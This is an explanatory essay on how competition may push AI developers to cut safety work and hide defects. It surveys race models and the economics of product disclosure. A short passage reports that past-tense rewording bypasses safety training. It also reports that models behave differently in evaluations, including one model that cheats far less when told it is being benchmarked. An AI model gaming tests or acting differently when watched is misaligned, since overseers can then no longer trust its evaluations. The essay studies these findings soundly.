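# Competitive cost-cutting and hidden safety defects in AI

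## The scenario and what it assumes

A small number of companies develop the most capable AI models, the trained programs that run chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. These companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and they mostly decide for themselves how much testing and protection a model gets before release. Researchers in AI governance have worried for years that one company will cut its safety work to ship sooner, its rivals will cut theirs to keep up, and every model on the market will end up less safe than the companies would jointly have chosen. This is usually called a race to the bottom. Competition can in principle also produce a race to the top, in which firms raise their safety effort because customers, staff or regulators reward it.

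Add secrecy, and the worry becomes a chain with five links:

1. A developer weakens a safeguard.
2. It gains speed or market share by doing so.
3. Rivals follow.
4. The resulting defects go untested or undisclosed.
5. The defects reach the businesses that build on the model, the people who use it, and later models.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, describes a version of most of this scenario. One company cuts safety testing to deploy sooner, which worsens its competitors' prospects. They then cut short their own evaluations, and companies may release models despite known vulnerabilities. But each step can happen without the next. A company might drop a test and gain nothing, or gain a lot without competitors copying it, so good evidence for one step is only weak support for the others.

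### Costs, bystanders and used cars

A safeguard is anything a developer does to make a model safer that takes extra time or money or makes the model less useful. Examples include testing, monitoring, delaying a release, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a speed limit on self-driving cars, which makes the cars safer but journeys longer. Passengers notice the longer journeys every day but don't notice when the limit prevents a crash.

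Some of the benefit also goes to people who never bought the car. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes can hurt pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car. Economists call the harm to pedestrians an externality because it falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. The car's price does not reflect that harm, so the manufacturer has too little reason to prevent it.

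The scenario also assumes an information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows more about the product than the buyer does. Someone selling a used car has driven it for years, while the buyer gets twenty minutes with it. This lets the seller conceal defects, which are properties of a product that can cause harm and that a buyer would want to know about. He can avoid having the brakes checked before the sale (not testing), know that they are worn and keep quiet (silence), or tell the buyer that they are new (misreporting). Only misreporting requires a lie, so looking only for lies would miss the other two. A seller who never had the brakes checked, for example, can truthfully deny knowing of any fault.

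A defect can also stay in a product without anyone deciding to hide it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI companies an idea that came out of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Engineers had documented damage to the rocket boosters' seals in the years before the accident, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The managers who approved the last launch believed it was safe. If AI companies fail in this way, "concealment" is partly the wrong word, because the defect is on file but the staff no longer consider it a defect. The paper argues that the same drift is under way in AI. Its evidence is mostly similarities between AI companies and past disasters, which make the drift plausible but don't show how large it is.

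### Why safety is hard to shop for

A buyer can look up a model's price and time its answers, but safety is harder to check because it depends on how the model handles requests nobody has tried yet. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, describes how poorly ordinary testing deals with this problem. Rewording a harmful request in the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. In one study, researchers tuned language models to sound warmer and more empathetic, and the tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a customer comparing those scores would not have noticed the problem.

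Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use, sometimes better and sometimes worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared how six models handled safety-relevant decisions in evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the forum writer peralice (2026), reports a small experiment suggesting that tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in 7% when the prompt included a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%).

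That experiment took a couple of days and used one task for the comparison, and its author calls it very tentative. Its result may still be consistent with the OpenAI work, where telling a model only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Hsu and Arnesen did find large shifts when they told models what the evaluation was for, and the line in peralice's prompt partly did that. In any case, a safety score may make a model look more or less safe than it is, and a buyer can't tell which from the score alone.

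Outside experts can judge safety somewhat better than customers can, but they also lack information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a company's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They also see a risk of adverse selection, in which worse products drive out better ones, because careless developers can make claims similar to those of careful developers while spending less on safety. Labels may help. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reports a user study simulating a market of good and bad AI systems, in which even a simple badge could reduce harmful adoption, provided that the low-accuracy label reliably identified the bad systems.

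### Where the idea came from

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, began by asking why companies make safe products at all. They named three ordinary incentives: market forces, liability law and regulation. Customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, courts make firms pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards.

For AI, they thought each of these might be weak. Customers can't inspect a complex model, just as they can't inspect aviation software, and waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor plan if the failure is irreversible. Liability works badly when harm is diffuse, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, because courts can't easily attribute it to one firm. It also works badly when harm is enormous, because a company can't pay out more than it has and so has less reason to worry about losses beyond that point. Regulators need a detailed grasp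 of a fast-moving technology, and companies can move to another country. The point about regulation is now somewhat dated. In 2019 little regulation was aimed at AI, but by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, China, the European Union and the United States had all begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, required disclosures and incident reporting.

Competition enters as something that weakens the incentives further. If coming first is worth more than coming second, speed is worth more in a race than outside one. A company that shifts effort from safety to speed improves its own expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do likewise. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem: all the companies would be better off if all took care, yet each has a reason not to. They express the choice as a simple inequality. A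 company does better by taking care when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *p* is the probability, in the company's own estimate, that its rival will take care. The other letters are the company's payoffs: *a* if both take care, *b* if only this company does, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 3, *b* is 0, *c* is 4 and *d* is 1. Then the company does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival more won't help. If fines or departing customers reduce *c* from 4 to 2, taking care becomes the better choice when the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Because trust helps only under some payoffs, Askell and colleagues look for ways to change both trust and the payoffs.

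The paper presents its argument as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast. It notes that drug companies also profit from being early, yet drug safety has not collapsed. Its best explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised minimum safety standards in older industries. If so, the danger comes more from the weak institutions around AI than from competition itself. The paper also concedes that being first may bring no advantage, since later entrants can often learn from the leader's mistakes.

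Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that developers who follow rigorous safety procedures will be slower, and that market pressure will push even those who want to take care to keep up. They offer three precedents. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, developed the Pinto on a 25-month plan and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried out a new airliner to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. At Bhopal in India, a Union Carbide subsidiary neglected maintenance and training as profits fell, before the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands. The paper doesn't describe any rival cutting its own safety in response, so these cases bear only on whether competitive pressure can lead one firm to weaken its safeguards. Bhopal is weaker evidence even for that, since profits can fall for reasons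 other than competition.

Bengio and colleagues' passage on market failure is the current reference statement of the argument. They write that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many AI harms fall on third parties. Their example is a system that someone uses to make sexual images of a person without consent, where the product's price does not reflect the harm to the victim. Firms that spend heavily on reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Liability is an uncertain remedy because responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the text, which gives it some authority. But the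 claim about competitive disadvantage is qualified by "may", and the passage describes an incentive without establishing whether companies have acted on it.

### What each link needs

The first link holds only if a developer reduces a useful safeguard partly because of competition. Policy changes are fairly easy to find. For instance, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) covers Anthropic's decision to narrow the conditions under which it would delay a risky model. Showing why a company made a change, and what effect it had, is harder. It would count against the link if the old safeguard had caught nothing, if a better one replaced it, or if the company would have dropped it without competition.

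A developer gains from cutting safety work only if that work slows it down or reduces its sales, and if speed or sales are worth having. Quick, inexpensive safeguards would remove the gain. So would customers who pay extra for reliability. Brundage and colleagues think governments and regulated industries are likely to do so if independent auditors can vouch for a developer's claims.

A rival counts as following only if it lowers its own safety effort *because* another firm has done so or because it expects that firm to. Two companies that loosen their rules in the same month may both be responding to a change of government. The scenario also contains a tension, because a rival cannot copy a cut that it cannot see. It may still cut on suspicion alone, so the link between firms often has to depend on what they expect of each other. Rivals that keep their standards and lose nothing, or that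 slow down, would be evidence against this link. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows in a formal model that competition can lead firms either to release too early or to hold back so that they can learn from a competitor's experience.

Concealment requires that a developer knew about a defect, or could have found it with reasonable effort, and did not tell those who needed to know. Prompt publication and successful outside testing both count as evidence against it. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that British and American government testers found before release and that the developers then fixed. Publishing every detail of a weakness could help attackers exploit it, so the fair test is whether the company told the people who could act on the information.

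The last link is between the upstream provider, which develops a general model, and the downstream firm, which builds a product on it. Bengio and colleagues observe that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it. For that to happen, the fault must get past the downstream firm's tests and filters, and the product must use the model in a way that triggers it. The fault reaches later models only if it survives retraining and the developer doesn't remove it.

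### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models show which assumptions produce a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one in which low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. Experiments test whether people behave as the models predict, but in games with artificial stakes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players took the unsafe option more often when they were behind. Statistics can measure how large an effect is and how often it occurs, but the long records come from other industries. Case histories show the mechanism in detail but cannot establish how often it ends in failure, as Barkett and colleagues admit of their own. Testimony can reveal motives that no document records, though witnesses have interests and disagree. For example, one expert quoted in *Prioritization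 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, believed that industry could make the race less intense by "very easy" means. Competition does not always reduce safety, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions, so its effects need to be established in each setting.

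## Models of when rivals follow

A small game with invented numbers shows how cutting safeguards can pay each firm and still leave all of them worse off. Two firms share a market worth 100, and safeguards cost each firm 10. If both pay for them, each gets half the market and keeps 40. If only one firm drops its safeguards, it saves the 10 and also takes 70 of the market, because its product comes out sooner or refuses fewer requests. But each firm that cuts adds a 10% chance of an accident, and an accident costs *both* firms 60, perhaps because customers lose faith in the whole industry. A firm's expected profit is then:

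| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 40 | 14 |
| **Firm cuts** | 64 | 38 |

If only one firm cuts safeguards, it gets 70 minus 6 for the accident risk (10% of 60). Its rival gets the remaining 30, minus 10 for safeguards and 6 for the same accident risk. If both cut, each gets 50 minus 12 for the accident risk. A firm earns 24 more by cutting, whatever its rival does. So both cut, and each gets 38 instead of the 40 it would get if neither cut.

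This result depends heavily on the numbers. A firm that cuts gains 30 (20 in market taken from its rival and 10 in savings) and adds only 6 to its own expected accident losses. If an accident cost each firm more than 300, the added risk would outweigh the gain and staying careful would be the best choice. Staying careful is also best if buyers can see how safe each product is and leave a firm that cuts alone with only 45 of the market. That firm then gets 39, but would get 40 if it stayed careful. Its careful rival also gets 39, but would get 38 if it cut too. These changes match two of the five conditions that Askell and colleagues think help companies cooperate on safety: a large shared loss if everyone is careless, and a small gain for a company that cheats.

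Now suppose that an accident also does 200 of harm to outsiders. When both firms cut, they lose 4 between them, while outsiders can expect to lose 40. The table doesn't change, because neither firm bears the outsiders' loss. Making the cutter compensate outsiders would raise the cost of a cut from 6 to 26, which is still less than the 30 it gains. Care would be more profitable only if the cutter had to compensate its rival as well. If an accident cost each firm only 40, the firms would earn 42 each when both cut. That wouldn't be a race to the bottom, since they would jointly choose this outcome, but outsiders would still expect to lose 40.

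This game is an odd model of rivals following each other, because each firm cuts whatever the other does, and would do so even if it knew nothing about its rival. For one cut to cause another, cutting must be the better choice only when the rival cuts. Fines can create this condition, as in the inequality that Askell and colleagues use. If fines cost a lone cutter 30, it gets 34, so a firm that is sure its rival will be careful does better by staying careful and getting 40. If the rival cuts, a firm gets 38 by cutting and 14 by being careful. It is therefore stable for both firms to be careful or for both to cut. With these numbers, a firm does better by cutting if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will.

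### Skill, safety and what the teams know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A more capable team can therefore take precautions and still win, but a less capable team can raise its score by dropping them.

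The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's safety matters, since nobody else's AI gets built. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

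Take *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount. This raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. On the other side, the team was going to win one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster slightly more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

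*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than that. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Safety rises when skill counts for more, because skimping then buys less. More enmity and more teams both lower it.

The surprising part is what happens when the teams learn more. If each team knows its own capability, the weak ones cut the most. If everyone knows everyone's, the best team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e* (again up to 1). It keeps just little enough safety that the runner-up doesn't find it worthwhile to undercut. Setting *μ* at 2 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

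| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands relative to its rivals can't tell whether cutting safety slightly would change the result, and usually it wouldn't, but a leader that sees a rival close behind knows that it would. With two teams and full enmity, the lead is small enough in three races out of four that the winner skimps on safety. In the fourth, the leader is completely safe, but because safety is already at its maximum, these races can't make up for the close ones.

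Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, full information can be safer than private information. Having more teams can also reduce risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak and therefore reckless team is unlikely to come first.

The information in the model concerns capability, so this is not an argument for secrecy about safety. Teams choose their safety levels simultaneously, and no team sees another's choice. Publishing test results or safety procedures is a different kind of openness, which the model does not include.

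*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous capability only after seeing evidence of it. The warning helps people defend themselves, but it also reveals something about the laboratory's progress, and a rival may respond by bringing forward its next research investment. Laboratories that are further ahead therefore withhold more warnings. Subsidising reports produces more of them, but also makes each one more likely to prompt a rival to invest sooner. Adding a confidential channel can considerably reduce that effect.

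### Racing and pacing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, but real developers choose repeatedly and can react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this repeated interaction in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They start from AI executives' 2026 calls for pacing, which means holding back capability development so that safety work can catch up. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would do this without a government forcing them to.

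At every moment, each firm picks a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The leading firm's capability is the *capability frontier*. A *safety threshold*, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good at any moment, and the chance of this rises or stays the same as the gap between frontier and threshold widens. A trailing firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because its capability doesn't affect that gap.

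A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's capability rises, with *α* larger than *β*. If both firms race, profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both advance only as fast as the safety threshold, profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*).

Fudenberg and Koh then compare two ways of behaving. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may slow down or pause to let its rival and safety draw level. From then on both keep step with the threshold. (If the frontier is already far above it, the leader races even under the pacing strategy, since waiting would take too long.) Which behaviour can last depends on what they call the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race forever starting from the threshold. There are three regions:

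- **Only racing**, when the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). This is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing together. If the danger to their profits is smaller than that, racing pays better even if the rival would have cooperated.
- **Both**, when it lies between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*. Pacing lasts if each firm expects it from the other, and so does racing.
- **Only pacing**, when it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, the growth in its own profits that a firm gives up by slowing alone. Here racing forever can't last, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

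In one of the paper's numerical examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard at 0.9. Two firms that start level at the threshold would each get 0.40 by pacing together and 0.34 by racing (in multiples of their initial profit rate). A firm with a small lead over a rival that will race regardless gets 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races at once. It therefore races, for a gain of about 1.5%, although both firms would prefer to pace together. This is the same trap as in the game with fines, where a firm's belief about its rival determines which stable outcome it gets.

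In this model, greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms all make restraint easier. That is somewhat reassuring about catastrophes that would ruin the developers too, but much less so about the defects that matter most in an ordinary market, which may hurt users or strangers without threatening anyone's business. Such defects put the firms in the first region, where racing is the only sustainable outcome. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took some account of losses to society.

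So far each firm has seen its rival's capability as it develops. But AI companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell, so the paper adds a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly goes to full speed while the other keeps pacing gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay. If the delay is six months and *g* is one half, the firm is three months of full-speed work ahead when the rival notices. The rival can then race in retaliation, but it can't make up those three months.

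Pacing fails at any delay when the effective hazard is low, and can survive any delay when the hazard is high. In between, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, pacing survives only if the delay is shorter than a critical length. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

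This model assumes that safety progress occurs at a fixed rate, so neither firm can cut its testing or fire its safety team. This is an important limitation for the race-to-the-bottom argument, because the only safeguard the model covers is going slower. Its results apply to other safeguards only by analogy.

### How many rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually means more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases the share that goes to speed. They also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even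 though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

Dziuda says a firm might race towards an expected loss because a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This explanation comes from a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the corresponding part of its model the "suicide region", and finds that well-designed liability and sharing the prize both weaken the incentive to race.

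In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about how the number of rivals affects risk. In this model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make a player's version stronger against competitors' versions, and the loosest version on the market sets the risk for everyone. All players end up with the same restrictions, at a level that depends only on the player keenest to win. Two players is the worst case, provided that no player values winning more than it fears the catastrophe. With many rivals, loosening restrictions a little is less likely to change who wins, while the catastrophe is just as bad for the player who triggers it.

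The two results are compatible because the models describe different situations. In the later model, adding firms splits a fixed pool of resources further. The earlier model leaves out resources, and a firm that shows restraint loses only competitive strength. Anyone applying either model to the AI industry has to decide which situation is closer to it, which they can't tell from the number of companies.

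Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to separate the reasons AI laboratories rush. In its model, three laboratories go through a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower leaves more time for safety research. Gan assumes that racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the laboratories had to adopt the common pace that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

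Two forces push them away from that pace. One is the hazard externality, since each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. The other is the contest, in which arriving early takes a share of the commercial prize from the others. Gan measures both by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a laboratory accepts it. The required reduction is 0.25% under the common rule, 0.75% with three separate laboratories and no reward for speed, and 8.3% with the contest.

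By that measure the contest explains nearly all of the gap, but its share of the risk depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, which leaves the contest with only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the assumed danger of racing is 25% instead of 75%. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The result therefore describes what would have to be true for companies to race that hard, and doesn't measure how strong the real contest is.

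In Gan's calculations, the risk rises with the number of laboratories, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures are for a fixed total hazard divided among the laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard instead, individual laboratories may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan computed, up to five laboratories.

Rivals can also follow a firm that slows down. When only one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the common pace, the others cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. The Harris summary also reports that a firm's credible commitment to go slower should make competitors slow down. But Gan finds that when the prize is small compared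 with what a laboratory earns without winning it, rivals can respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. The models therefore support some race to the top, but a weak one if a single company has to start it.

### Following a cut that nobody sees

A developer that quietly drops a test doesn't announce it, so it matters what these models let a firm observe before it acts.

| Model | What a firm chooses | What it sees of its rivals first |
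|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety level, once | Capability, in one version |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Split between speed and safety, once | No choices |
| Polborn | Restrictions on the technology, once | No choices |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Share of computing power for research, once | No choices |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Development speed, all the time | Capability, at once or after a delay |
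| Choi and colleagues | When to release | Whether an earlier release proved safe |

No firm in these set-ups watches its rival's safety effort and responds to it. Polborn comes closest, remarking that if the players moved one after another, only the safest equilibrium would remain.

In the models where firms choose once, a firm "follows" its rivals by anticipating them. It works out what they have reason to do and chooses its best response. It can do this even when cuts are hidden, because it doesn't need to see them. But this means the second firm isn't reacting to the first firm's cut and would have made its own anyway.

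These models also assume that firms correctly predict whether their rivals will cut safeguards. A company that wrongly trusts its rival will keep its own safeguards and lose business, while mistaken suspicion will lead a company to cut safeguards first and start a race.

Rivals can react to the visible effects of a hidden cut. In the opening game, the careful firm sees its market share fall from 50 to 30 and its rival's product come out sooner, but it doesn't know whether the reason is, say, a skipped test or better engineers. Choi and colleagues model a roughly similar reaction, in which a firm releases early because it expects its rival to, although both would be better off waiting. They call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". It is more likely when being first brings a larger advantage and when the firms' products are similar enough to share the same faults. As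 the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, firms instead hold back to learn from each other's releases, and eventually none of them releases early.

Secrecy matters more when the firms meet repeatedly, because the threat that a rival will follow a cut can then keep them careful. Suppose the two firms in the opening game play it every month and count next month's profit as worth 1% less than this month's. Each promises to stay careful until it discovers a cut, and to cut forever afterwards. A cheat earns 64 a month until the rival finds out and 38 a month from then on, instead of a steady 40. Cheating pays only if the rival takes at least eight months to find out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that people in laboratory races respond to what their rivals did earlier, so the threat isn't purely theoretical. But it deters only cuts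 that are discovered soon enough, and a skipped safety test may stay hidden for much longer than a faster model does.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier 2026 paper, *Racing to Ruin*, suggests that better visibility can sometimes make things worse. In its model, each firm decides when to stop developing and can't start again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster is certain, since a firm that stops can't count on its rival finding out in time to stop as well. When each firm thinks it too likely that the other is a "crazy type" that never stops, they always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first becomes safe again only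 when detection is fast enough.

Whether information helps depends on what it is about and whether firms can still act on it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close the race is and then make a single choice, so a leader mainly uses the knowledge to decide when to skimp. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's move, so the same kind of knowledge deters a firm from breaking away. Gan considers a more extreme openness, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and in the model they voluntarily slow to the common pace. Real publication is late and incomplete, as Gan acknowledges, and whatever a laboratory withholds gives it a reason to race again.

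## Why a firm hides a defect or avoids finding it

A firm that has cut its safeguards must decide what to tell its customers and whether to look for the resulting defects. The economic theory of these decisions began with analysis of the used-car market.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that hidden quality can destroy a market in which every sale would make both sides better off. (A lemon is a bad car.) In his example, the quality of used cars varies evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, but buyers can't observe quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price drops, the best of the remaining cars leave the market, and the rest are again worth less to buyers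 than the price. Because this happens at every price, no cars are sold.

Akerlof also explains why sellers in such a market let quality decline. When buyers judge a product by the average of its kind, a seller who improves his own goods mostly raises the reputation of all such goods. Similarly, an AI developer that adds a safeguard its customers can't see pays the whole cost but shares the credit with its competitors. Misreporting makes this worse. In Akerlof's account, dishonesty drives out honest business as well as losing cheated buyers their money. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave him a share of that year's economics prize, called the article "probably the single most important contribution" to the economics of information.

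### Why sellers might disclose everything

In Akerlof's used-car model, sellers cannot prove that a car is good. If they could, even sellers of bad cars might end up telling the truth.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many it has. He can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples later and can hold him to what he said. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what they hear, so the seller does best by stating the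 true number. Economists call this unraveling. The best sellers disclose first, which makes silence look worse, so the next best disclose too, and so on.

The argument holds even when the seller is a monopolist, as in Grossman's model. It requires a rule against lying, but no disclosure law. Grossman extends it to products whose quality is hard to describe but whose failures are easy to observe. A full warranty on such a product serves as disclosure, and a seller who offers less appears to be hiding something.

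If unraveling worked for AI models, developers would publish their own bad test results, and this part of the race-to-the-bottom scenario would fail. But unraveling requires that the seller knows the product's quality, that buyers know he knows it, and that they can check his claims. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion as Grossman and acknowledged how demanding the assumptions are. His buyers must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", so that they notice whenever the salesman withholds something.

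Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a developer ran 200 safety tests but its customers would read only ten results, it would publish the ten best. Customers could allow for this if they knew there were 200 tests, but they would be much too impressed if they thought there were only ten.

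Buyers may also never think of the danger. In *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) model a firm that becomes less likely to disclose a harmful property as the share of buyers unaware of it grows. Daughety and Reinganum (2006), in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, find that a small fraction of optimists who always buy as if the product were safe raises the profits of safe and unsafe products alike and weakens the incentive to disclose. Firms may stay silent even when buyers are attentive, if products differ in several ways and tastes vary. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, find that firms with good products, as well as those with bad ones, sometimes don't disclose their quality even though disclosure is free.

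*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* reports that unraveling is often incomplete in practice. Food companies, for example, tend to publish nutrition facts voluntarily when the facts are good and often omit them when they are bad. The paper tested both partial and full disclosure in its simulated market.

### What a test is worth

For safety testing, the most damaging gap in the argument is that a silent firm may not know whether its product has the defect. The seller in Grossman's example has counted his apples, but a developer that reports nothing about a hazard may never have tested for it. It may also have run the test and disliked the result, and its customers can't tell which.

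Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Each firm can pay to learn how harmful its product is, at a cost that varies from firm to firm. A firm that knows the answer can prove it to buyers. Under voluntary disclosure the firm chooses whether to do so, and under mandatory disclosure it has to reveal whatever it knows. Neither rule forces a firm to test. Polinsky and Shavell first assume that firms aren't liable for harm.

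In a simple example of the model, every buyer values the product at 100, making it costs nothing, and its expected harm is equally likely to be 0 or 40. Buyers pay 100 minus the harm they expect. Half the firms can test cheaply and do so, and the rest don't test because it is too expensive.

Take voluntary disclosure first. Out of 100 firms, 50 haven't tested, and their products have an average harm of 20. Another 25 have tested and found a harm of 40. They keep quiet. The last 25 have found no harm, and they announce it. Buyers therefore face 75 silent firms with an average harm of

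(50 × 20 + 25 × 40) / 75 = 26.67

and pay 73.33 for a silent firm's product. Under mandatory disclosure, silence can only mean that a firm hasn't tested, so buyers expect a harm of 20 and pay 80.

| What a firm earns | Voluntary disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Not tested** | 73.33 | 80 |
| **Tested, harm is 0** | 100 | 100 |
| **Tested, harm is 40** | 73.33 | 60 |
| **Average if it tests** | 86.67 | 80 |
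| **Gain from testing** | 13.33 | 0 |

Under voluntary disclosure, good news raises the firm's price by 26.67, and the firm can hide bad news without lowering its price. Good news comes half the time, so testing is worth 13.33 on average, and every firm that can test for less than that will do so. Under mandatory disclosure, the firm gains 20 from good news and loses 20 from bad news, so testing is worth nothing on average. No firm pays for it, and the law produces no information.

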